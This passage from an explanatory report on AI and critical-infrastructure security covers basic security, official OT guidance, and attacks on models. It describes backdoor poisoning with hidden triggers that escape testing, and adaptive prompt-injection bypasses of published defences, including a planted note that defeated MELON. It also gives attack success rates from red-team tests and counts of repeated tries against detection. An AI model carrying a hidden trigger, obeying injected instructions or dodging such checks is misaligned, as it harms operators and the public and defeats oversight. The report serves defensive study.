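Even an agent that no attacker could reach would sometimes make mistakes. Bliss and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a lack of behavioural guarantees. An engineer can read a firewall rule and know that it will block a certain address every time, but a generative model that judges whether a message is hostile may give different answers to the same message. Testing can show how often the model is right, but even experts may be unable to predict or explain what it does in a particular case. According to the National Academies publication, people may also overestimate such a model's reliability or credit it with human qualities.

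The contrast is less sharp in practice, because nobody can fully predict how a large conventional program will behave either. That is why such programs contain the flaws that defenders now use AI to find. But some properties of ordinary code can be proved, as Claude did for 123 software libraries, and there is no comparable proof that a general-purpose model will give safe advice to a control room.

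Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems in infrastructure cope with uncertainty that statistics can represent, such as the usual variation in demand, but struggle with failures that spread from one component to the next. When a storm brings down a power line, its current moves to neighbouring lines. If one of those overloads and disconnects, the rest must carry even more. After three or four steps, the grid may be in a state that appears nowhere in the model's training data, and the model's past accuracy is then a poor guide to whether its next recommendation is right. Sharma and Pursiainen would therefore limit how far AI in infrastructure can act on its own.

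Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. This is a forecast, not evidence of how often such failures happen. ATARC (2026), a non-profit group that brings together US officials and technology companies, gathered opinions from practitioners, who named more familiar causes: poor data, narrow training sets and automation without clear limits. Several thought the greatest risks came from deploying AI without enough oversight.

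People and older machines also fail, so an AI's failures should be compared with those of whatever it replaces. A model that misses one intrusion in ten is better than a tired analyst who misses three. The comparison changes if many operators buy the same model. Ten analysts at ten water companies will usually make different mistakes on different days, whereas ten copies of a model may all make the same mistake when the same unusual event occurs. Switching to the model could therefore reduce the average number of failures and still make the worst day much worse.

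### The cost of adding safeguards later

Pendleton and colleagues draw their remedies from methods industries have used to bring earlier technologies safely into critical systems. Their recommendations are for federal and state governments, companies and other organisations. Writing in HSToday, Kolasky more specifically recommends mapping the systems AI depends on, building security into software from the start, monitoring that software, keeping out hostile countries' technology and running stress tests to see whether one failure would spread. Kolasky also recommends that local emergency services know where the important sites are.

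Pendleton and colleagues consider all this urgent because operators will soon find it "difficult and prohibitively costly to reverse course". They also think now is a good time to act, because companies are investing so heavily in AI that some of the money could pay for resilience, and enthusiasm for AI is strong enough that a few extra requirements would not end it.

Whether it pays to act early depends on more than the price. Suppose that an operator will eventually need some safeguard. Let *c* be the cost of building it in now, *r* the cost of adding it later and *L* the losses in the meantime from not having it. Let *q* be the chance that the safeguard chosen today turns out to work. If it does not, the operator has spent *c* and still faces *r* and *L*. Building it now is worthwhile on average if

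*c* < *q*(*r* + *L*)

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million to build now or $3 million later, and going without it until then would cause $2 million in losses. It is worth building now if it has more than a 20% chance of working. A manual switch that disconnects the AI from a pump would easily exceed that threshold, because engineers know how to build one. A filter against this year's prompt injections might not, because attackers will change their wording and the vendor may replace the model within a year.

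The premise is therefore strongest for the long-lived parts of a system. Regan (2026), in *Powering the Future*, reports Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University's argument that rebuilding the power grid to meet AI's demand for electricity is a "once-in-a-generation" chance to build in security. In testimony to Congress, Krejsa (2025) called the same rebuilding both the greatest near-term vulnerability and the best opportunity. Grid equipment can stay in place for decades, so a mistake made now could last as long. An AI model is easier to replace, unless the operator has designed the control room around it or dismissed all the staff who could work without it.

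### The comparison with the early internet

Bliss et al. and Pendleton et al. both support the fourth premise with the history of the internet. Bliss et al. write that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies connected their computers far faster than they learned to secure them. A company could show customers what a new product did but could not easily show that it was secure, so security got less attention. Secure programming practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance developed only after serious incidents. Pendleton et al. point to utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

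In 1998, Cris Thomas and six other members of the hacker group L0pht warned a US Senate hearing that the internet was fundamentally broken. In *28 Years Later*, Thomas (2026) complains that programmers still write vulnerable code and patch it afterwards. The National Academies quote Bliss's explanation that, unless incentives reward security, it will "continue to receive less attention than capability deployment".

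Leaving security until later was very expensive. In January 2003, SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers), scanned over 90% of the internet within ten minutes of its release. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls that the investment bank where he worked disconnected from the internet for a week. He cites an estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. Many of the worms exploited Microsoft's software, and the company eventually stopped 8,500 employees from developing new Windows features and spent two months retraining staff to write secure software.

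That pause amounts to about 1,400 person-years of work. Even at an assumed $300,000 per person per year, it would have cost about $0.4 billion, a tiny fraction of the losses. Microsoft's later security work cost more, but in terms of the inequality above, *L* was probably far larger than *r*. Waiting was expensive mainly because of the damage in the meantime, most of which fell on Microsoft's customers. A company deciding for itself when to improve its security would have ignored most of that damage.

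Internet worms spread so fast because nearly all computers had the same flaws. A few AI models now serve a great many organisations, so a flaw in one model could likewise affect many of them. David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, points out that the internet never had a reliable way to establish who someone is, and he sees the same question as now open for AI agents (Woods, 2026, *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*). A bank that receives a request from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and who is liable if it does harm.

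But once Microsoft decided to repair its software, its programmers could find the faulty line, correct it and send the correction to every customer. Nobody can remove a language model's susceptibility to prompt injection this way, because no single line is at fault. There is therefore less reason to hope that an early effort to secure AI would work as well as Microsoft's did. It is also riskier to become dependent on AI first and hope to repair it afterwards.

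Clark sees political differences too. In the 1970s the internet's designers were "just twelve dudes in a room" and drew little public attention. Now "the whole world is watching", and governments are acting within years instead of decades. Clark also doubts that one company will dominate AI, because people can use different models and still keep in touch, whereas people on different social networks lose touch with one another. An office worker can switch models easily, but a utility that has tested one model with its own equipment for a year may find it much harder.

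Healey draws a different lesson from the same history. The worms exploited flaws in ordinary software, and he expects something similar to happen again as AI uncovers tens of thousands of new flaws. On this reading, the history of the early internet is at least as strong an argument for using AI to repair ordinary software as for securing AI. However, he expects AI-driven defence to help mainly organisations with large security budgets and those that can rely on big AI companies for protection, and to leave out much of the operational technology in infrastructure.

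### Whether defenders should wait for secure AI

An obvious objection is that attackers will not hold off until AI is secure, so defenders need to use it now. Healey writes that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it has fallen from about ten months to three hours in five years. Organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. If AI could shorten that delay, withholding it until somebody solves prompt injection would do harm.

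Few supporters of equal priority propose giving up AI for defence. Bliss told ASU News, in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), that defenders need to use AI across their systems, as attackers already can. England describes the main task as shortening the period in which attackers have the advantage. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards to accompany AI's expansion, not stop it. The practitioners ATARC consulted called securing AI a "first-order cyber mission", but also thought AI worked well on clearly defined problems if people kept the authority to decide. R Street (2025), a think tank that favours limited government, sees AI agents as useful assistants to overstretched security teams and wants developers to design them securely as they deploy them.

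Using AI for defence while making it secure and reliable is easiest where mistakes do little harm, as in the search for software flaws, which can start today. Meanwhile, specialists can test an agent that disconnects machines in a plant, first on recorded data, then as an adviser to the operators, and only later with the power to act. This testing delays the agent's use in the plant without slowing the search for flaws, but it takes up time the specialists could have spent repairing software.

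Robert M. Lee comes closer to asking for delay. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor their own control networks, where some attackers are already present. He wants governance and monitoring in place first. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, so this order suits his business, but it also has a practical basis. If a pump stops unexpectedly at a plant with no record of the commands on its control network, the engineers cannot tell whether an intruder, a worn part or the new AI tool caused it.

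## The case for basic security, manual fallbacks and limited use of AI

Another group of specialists would spend most of the available money on measures that, like the record of commands Lee wants, do not require AI. In their view, a water company stays in service because its staff have changed the default password on the pump controller, kept the controller off the internet, installed updates and trained the night shift to run the pumps by hand. Using AI for defence and securing AI systems both take engineers away from that work. A company that uses little AI has little AI to secure, and one that can run without its computers loses less when an attacker gets into them.

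Recent attacks on American water systems support this view. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers hit hundreds of these systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with ordinary office systems. A manufacturer's default password is often in the manual, so an attacker can log in as an engineer would. An AI tool that searched the devices' code for unknown flaws would not have prevented these attacks.

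Many organisations do not know what equipment they have, so they cannot take basic steps such as changing the password on every controller. According to Greig, government auditors found that only 7 of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked operational technology (OT) and similar devices more than a year after the deadline.

### The Billington summit

Senior officials and industry executives took the same position in September 2026 at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, a Washington conference for government and the security industry. They warned that simple failures still do more damage than anything attackers do with AI (Geller, 2026, *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*). Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's cyber division, said that "the same things that would have prevented the attacks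 of yesterday" would stop attacks over the next 18 months.

In *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026), Bilnoski says FBI agents keep finding in their investigations that the same basic security measures were neglected, even in cases that involve AI. The FBI promotes ten such measures, including a second proof of identity at login. Bilnoski also sees an exponential increase in the use of AI by criminals and governments, which he does not think has peaked.

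These investigations show how attackers got in, but not what they would have done if that route had been closed. An attacker whose model can find new flaws may still prefer a stolen password because it is quicker. Once operators fix their passwords, the same attacker may exploit those flaws instead. Basic measures would still stop attackers who have no such alternative, and would slow the others. Past cases support Bilnoski's forecast for the next 18 months only if attackers' methods change slowly.

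Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, told the summit that AI had not created new problems in finding flaws and writing code but had exposed ones that organisations had neglected for decades (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). Supporters of AI-driven defence could agree, since they want AI to repair those old flaws. They differ from Cairncross mainly over whether the remedy is better tools or more staff and money for routine work.

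Kate, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not publish her surname, said in an interview with Powell for the professional body BCS that AI had made attacks faster but not noticeably more sophisticated. She said defenders had quickly caught some recent attacks that seemed to rely on AI-written code, because the attackers did not understand the subject well enough. She added that most of the recent incidents described as attacks on the AI supply chain were ordinary software supply chain attacks.

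Familiar measures may also limit much of the risk from AI itself. Experts cited in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) say that organisations can test language models and largely control them with well-established security and policy choices.

### The OT Cyber Coalition's recommendations

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, builds on this position with 18 recommendations for Congress and the administration. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. The recommendations aim to strengthen baseline security, bring AI-enabled defences into OT, and keep services running during disruption. The report argues that this last aim, resilience, should be central to US policy on AI security.

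The coalition's members sell security products for industrial equipment, so they would gain from extra spending on the first two groups. Their support for drills in which staff run a plant by hand is more persuasive, because they have less to gain from those. But roundtables collect opinions, which can't show how many outages each recommendation would prevent, or whether a dollar spent on passwords does more good than one spent on AI.

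The report also cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). This is the respondents' own estimate, and those who have never tried to run a plant by hand for two days may well be too optimistic.

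John Strand, who owns a security testing company, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations were excellent but 15 or 20 years late. Operators cannot easily replace equipment that has supported an essential service for decades, and sometimes they cannot even isolate it without disrupting the service. This is a serious objection to the basics-first view. Separating the networks at an old plant may take years of rewiring around machines that have to keep running, and this kind of difficulty helps explain why many operators have neglected the basics for so long.

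### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power distributors

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. It was the first publicly known blackout caused by a cyber attack. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier by emailing malware-infected documents to staff. Firewalls separated the office networks from the control networks, but employees could log in to the control networks remotely with just a password. The attackers stole passwords, learned how the systems worked, and then opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations while some operators watched the cursor move across their screens.

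The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely. They wiped the operators' computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout.

The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. But more than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working and crews were still operating breakers by hand. The 48 hours in the SANS survey is therefore a modest test by comparison.

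The case supports the basics-first view, with some qualifications. Separating the networks did not keep the attackers out, because they could cross from one to the other with a stolen password. Requiring a second proof of identity would have made that much harder. Good intrusion detection, with or without AI, might also have caught them during the months they spent inside. Manual operation kept the blackout to a few hours, though it did not prevent the attack.

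A more automated grid might recover more slowly from the same attack. If a company has *s* substations to visit and *c* crews, and each visit takes *h* hours including the drive, restoration takes roughly

*h* × *s* / *c*

Ten crews would take 4.5 hours to visit 30 substations at an hour and a half per visit. If automation has allowed the company to keep only three crews, the visits would take 15 hours. These figures are invented and assume that the crews still know the work. The order of reconnection matters because heaters and refrigerators all start at once when power returns, which can overload a line. Someone who has watched software manage this for ten years may not remember how to do it safely.

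But automation also shortens many ordinary blackouts. When a tree brings down a line, automatic switches can reroute power in minutes, without waiting for a crew. A grid operator that gave up these switches to prepare for a rare attack might leave customers without power for more hours overall. It makes more sense to keep the switches and pay for enough crews and practice to work without them. This annual expense is hard to defend after several years without an attack.

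### Guidance on AI in operational technology

The most detailed official advice on limiting AI in such places is CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which comes from nine security agencies in seven countries. The NSA (2025), one of the nine, announced its release on 3 December 2025. The document's four principles make operators justify each use of AI, but do not tell them to avoid it.

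The first principle is to understand AI, including how depending on it can erode skills. The agencies advise training staff to check a model's output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For example, an engineer who hears a pump grinding should not rely on a dashboard that shows it running normally.

The agencies' clearest warning here is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can hallucinate. Safety here means physical safety. A commentary in CyberScoop gives the example of a model at a water treatment plant that misreads odd sensor data and recommends a change that alters the chemical dose, which could make the water unsafe even if every security control is working.

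Under the second principle, operators should consider whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do. In the agencies' example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. Before buying anything, it sets targets that include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant. An attacker who takes over the model could then give bad advice about the generator but could not use the model's connection to stop the generator.

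According to the agencies, predictive models trained on measurements typically work close to the machinery, for example to spot unusual vibration in a motor, while language models typically work in the business network with data exported from the plant. A language model can therefore help plan next month's maintenance without being able to affect the equipment.

The third principle covers governance and testing. Operators should test a model first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment that is not in service, and finally in production. They should also decide in advance the level of performance below which the plant will return to a system without AI. The agencies warn that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office IT, so certification may be weak evidence that a model is fit for use in a power plant.

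The fourth principle is to maintain human oversight and keep the service running if the AI fails. Staff should know how to bypass the model and how many false alarms to expect for each real fault. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps a day, one of which is about to fail. If it catches 95% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones, it produces about 20 false alarms for each real one. Operators who investigate 20 healthy pumps a day may start ignoring the alarms, and human oversight then provides little protection.

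Following the guidance is voluntary and takes a great deal of work. A large power company can build a test system and appoint a governance board, but a rural water company with two engineers probably cannot. The practical way for that company to follow the guidance is to keep AI out of its pump controls. Pendleton and colleagues explain that a model's error at a bank may produce an unnecessary fraud alert, while one in a utility's control system may cut off the water. The small company could use AI to draft letters and lose very little if the AI failed.

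### Resilience and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader argument for fallbacks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, keeping the best models from attackers will not be enough, and societies need to be able to absorb attacks that succeed. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central.

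A power company's spare transformer or practised crew is useful whatever caused the failure, even a storm. An AI defence against one kind of attack usually doesn't help with other failures. But Kapoor and colleagues argue that resilience is neglected without measuring the neglect, so their argument can't be used to decide how much money to shift towards resilience.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives an example that supports caution in high-stakes uses of AI. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent skill came from recognising patients whom doctors were already treating.

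Kapoor and colleagues do not favour limits for their own sake, however. They criticise people who treat existing organisations as fixed and resist useful technology, such as those who oppose self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would not support a utility that rejected a proven forecasting model just to preserve its old procedures.

### Less time for basic security

Supporters of AI-driven defence reply that AI is reducing the time that basic security depends on. Patching once a quarter worked tolerably well when attackers needed months to exploit a newly announced flaw. Starks reports that Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official at Billington, said organisations now have to patch continuously, starting with the greatest risks. Kate told Powell that AI would probably shorten the time between a flaw's announcement and its use in an attack.

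The reply is right about patching but less so about other basic measures. A strong password stays strong even if attackers can write code faster, and a controller without a network connection still can't be reached over the network, although someone might carry malware to it on a USB stick. Even a company that uses AI to patch within a day can still be exposed for 21 hours if attackers can exploit a flaw three hours after its announcement, as Healey's figures suggest. During those hours, the company depends on basic security to keep attackers from reaching the device.

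Some attacks will still move too fast for people to contain. Kate expects these to require automated responses with carefully limited permissions, and fears a divide between organisations that can use AI defensively and those that cannot. If a plant keeps its office network separate from the one that controls its pumps, an automated tool can disconnect an office computer without putting the pumps at risk. Basic security therefore makes AI defences safer to use, which is a better reason to do it first than the claim that it makes AI defences unnecessary.

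### AI that managers did not approve

A policy of limited use also depends on managers knowing where their organisation uses AI, and often they do not. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said that they brought their own tools. Both companies sell AI products. The survey covered office workers in general, not control-room staff, but a plant engineer can just as easily use a phone to ask a chatbot about a fault.

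Suppose the engineer uploads the plant's network diagram and asks which controller to check. CISA and ASD's ACSC list such diagrams among the data most valuable to attackers, because they remain useful for years. The company has now sent one to an outside service, despite its policy of not using AI. A ban may only make the engineer less likely to mention the upload. An approved tool with no connection to the control network, and with clear rules on what staff may upload, would probably protect the diagram better.

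Operators may also get AI as part of equipment they buy for other reasons. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some industrial devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to use it. A replacement controller could undo network separation that a plant spent years achieving. The agencies advise operators to ask vendors whether the device works without that connection, and to get a contractual right to switch the AI off. A small utility may have little power to insist on this, especially if only one company makes a controller that fits its pumps.

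## Can AI systems be made to withstand deliberate attack?

An operator that cannot switch off the AI in a new controller depends on how well that AI resists attack. An attacker can alter an input so that a trained model misjudges it (evasion), tamper with the data the model learns from (data poisoning), hide instructions in text it reads (prompt injection) or copy the model (weight theft). Each attack exploits a different weakness, so a defence against one often does not work against another.

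The standard reference for classifying such attacks is the current final edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, March 2025). It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in a system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge makes a large practical difference. Someone who has a copy of the model can calculate which change to an input will fool it, whereas someone who can only send inputs and read the answers has to find that change by trial and error, which takes longer and may set off an alarm.

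### Evasion

Evasion works because a model adds up many small pieces of evidence. Suppose that a bank uses a simple model to spot forged signatures. The model reads the brightness of 1,000 dots in a scan, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀ + *b*

Here the *x* values are the brightnesses, the *w* values are the weights and *b* is a constant. The bank rejects the signature if the score is above zero. Specialists call this a linear classifier.

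A forger who may change each dot by at most *e* can darken every dot that has a positive weight and lighten every dot that has a negative one. All the changes then lower the score, by a total of

*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₁₀₀₀|)

If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and *e* is 0.01, the score falls by 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0. A forgery that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, and the bank accepts it. Each dot contributed only 0.001 on average, and nobody looking at the scan would notice the difference.

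Dust or a poor scanner could change the dots by as much as the forger does but do far less harm, because about half of the random changes would raise the score and largely cancel those that lower it. With 1,000 weights of 0.1 each, random changes of 0.01 typically shift the score by about 0.03 (0.001 multiplied by the square root of 1,000). The forger's shift is about 30 times larger. The bank could therefore test its model on thousands of dirty scans, find it very reliable and still be fooled by a competent forger.

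The gap widens as the number of inputs grows, which is one reason image-recognition models are so easy to fool. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2015 that these models, though not linear, behave enough like linear ones for the same arithmetic to explain much of their weakness.

The forger needs to know which weights are positive, and can find out by changing one dot at a time if the bank reveals the score. The forger also controls the whole scan. An attacker who has taken over only some of a pump's sensors has a harder task. With ten inputs instead of 1,000, the same small changes shift the score by only 0.01, so the attacker has to falsify a reading by a large amount, which a second sensor can reveal.

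Developers can make evasion harder by searching for the most damaging change to each training example and training the model on the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gives image models meaningful protection if the search is repeated as the model changes during training. The protection covers only the kinds of change included in the search. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks fails quickly once attackers adapt.

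### Data poisoning

A poisoning attack takes place before the model is finished. Typically, the attacker plants training examples in which a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, always accompanies some chosen behaviour. The trained model then has a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. For example, a utility might train a model on old incident tickets, some written by a contractor. If every ticket that mentions a certain equipment code ends with "false alarm", the model may learn to dismiss real alarms that contain the code. Ordinary tests will not reveal the backdoor unless they happen to include that code.

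The utility could train a trial model on the contractor's tickets alone and see whether it misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show how such a check can fail in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of whole numbers, so no German words remained. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the newly trained copy answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael, and in English when questions did not mention him.

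The extra training time does not explain the result. Training for the same number of steps on only the 5,000 poisoned lists still produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model as the explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the task (writing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data cannot show which of the two goes with German. Suppose that the task is the stronger feature, with a value of 3 against 1 for the trigger. Training then looks for weights *a* and *b* such that

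3*a* + *b* = 1

while keeping *a*² + *b*² as small as possible, a common way of keeping a model simple. The solution is *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, so the task accounts for 0.9 of the effect and the name for 0.1. In an ordinary conversation, which has no lists of numbers, the name alone does almost nothing. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which adds the condition 3*a* = 0. Now *b* has to be 1, and the name alone is enough. The values 3 and 1 are invented, but any task feature stronger than the trigger gives the same pattern.

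The effect also appeared without hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained the same model on bird names that went out of use in the 19th century, again with the name Michael. Adding clean examples with modern bird names raised the share of replies in a 19th-century manner from 8.1% to 71.9%. The effect was smaller but more worrying with examples of cheating on tasks, where clean data raised the rate of harmful or hostile replies under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%.

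A company that buys training data in batches should therefore test the mixture it will use, because a batch that passes a test on its own can still do harm when combined with others. Measuring the share of poisoned data is not enough either, because a larger share can have less effect. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the German rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

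The experiments used models with four and eight billion weights, far smaller than those a large vendor would sell to a utility. The trigger also had to be present in the poisoned examples and absent from the clean ones. When the researchers removed the trigger, the effect in the German experiment disappeared. A utility could therefore replace names and equipment codes in bought data with neutral ones before training. That would remove some possible triggers, but the model could no longer learn anything true about particular equipment.

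### Prompt injection and adaptive attackers

Prompt injection requires no access to the model's training. In a direct attack, someone types hostile instructions into the chat. In an indirect attack, which matters more for infrastructure, the model reads the instructions in an email, web page or manual while doing a task for someone else. Most defences rely on the model, or a second model, to detect the hostile text.

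Many such defences looked excellent when first published. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of them in October 2025. Some are meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. The original papers mostly reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested the defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose search methods not tailored to the defence.

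Nasr and colleagues let the attacker respond to the defence. Their program generates hostile texts, tries them on the protected model, scores the results and writes variants of the most promising texts. It repeats this until an attack works or the budget runs out. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
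| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Add a carefully optimised protective instruction | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen the text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screen the text with a separate detector | 71% |
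| Data Sentinel | Check whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Run the task again without the user's request and compare the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request so that the model keeps following it. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as something the model had to do before it could carry out that request. MELON's second run asks the model only to summarise the material, and if the model still takes the same actions, the material must have caused them. To defeat MELON, the attacker added a note telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions, so the second run did not repeat the malicious actions.

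MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of attacks in a fixed test but let through 96% here. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore poor evidence of security. People were better than the automated search at finding attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%.

Real attackers often have less to work with than the attackers in these tests. For instance, the program that beat the detectors received their confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email to a utility would not see. Nasr and colleagues also think detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. The tests differed, so the percentages should not be used to rank the defences.

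### Success rates in late 2026

Newer models resist attacks much better, at least when the attacks are already known. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. The security company Gray Swan tested the model on 1,804 attacks from its public contests, in which people had tried to make AI agents leak data, destroy it or send money. A single try succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 tries, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

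OpenAI's models resist direct attacks, which come from the user, much better than indirect ones, which arrive in material the model reads, such as a document. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. For the later GPT-6 Sol, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures equivalent to success rates of 0.01% and 2.87%.

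Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. Gray Swan's engineers trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 tries at each scenario against newer models. They later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of tries that succeeded in Anthropic's tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that checks incoming material for hidden instructions.

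| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5's failure rate rose from 3% to 91% between the two tests because the attacker had improved, while the model stayed the same. The stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, even with probes in place.

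Fable 5.1's figure includes responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because the product passes a request to that model when a separate filter suspects that it involves hacking. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and all the successful attacks were against the older model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and followed the hidden instructions in none of them. If those had been independent tries, its true failure rate would very probably be below about 0.1%.

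That may mean the newest model is much harder to hijack. But the filter may also have sent the most aggressive attacks to the older model and left the newer one with easier cases. Either way, customers use the whole product, so the relevant figures for this attacker are 57% without probes and 13% with them. Anthropic describes the test as unusually generous to the attacker, who practised on the same scenarios used in the test and got many tries.

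Results were better in a test of agents that use a web browser. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with the company's strongest safeguards, none did in 110 scenarios. These safeguards combine the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Gray Swan was not involved in that test, and the attacks were first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

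Outside testers still find attacks that work. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including one of Google's Gemini 4 models. The company profits from concern about such attacks, but one successful attack is enough to show that a model is not immune.

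### One try and a hundred tries

A success rate of 1% per try sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If each try has a chance *p* of succeeding and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attack attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance that at least one of *k* = 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A stranger can make a hundred attempts on an agent that reads every incoming email by sending it a hundred emails.

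Real tries are not independent, so the success rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for attacks on an older model of 4.7% in one try, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. The formula would predict about 38% in ten tries and 99% in 100. This is probably because some tasks are easy to attack, while attacks on others rarely succeed.

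Suppose that attackers have a 10% chance per try against one task in ten and no chance against the others. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 tries at each task they will have broken into about 10% of the tasks, rather than the 63% expected if every task had a 1% rate. An operator who knew which tasks were vulnerable could keep the agent away from them. A published average doesn't help with this, so it is valuable to also report the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once, as Anthropic does for the Shade tests.

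The operator can also reduce *k*, the number of tries an attacker gets. If the agent's software raises an alarm on most failed attacks and someone blocks the sender after five tries, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 5% chance overall. As Anthropic points out, repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand companies makes a thousand tries, and no single company sees more than one.

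### Separating instructions from data

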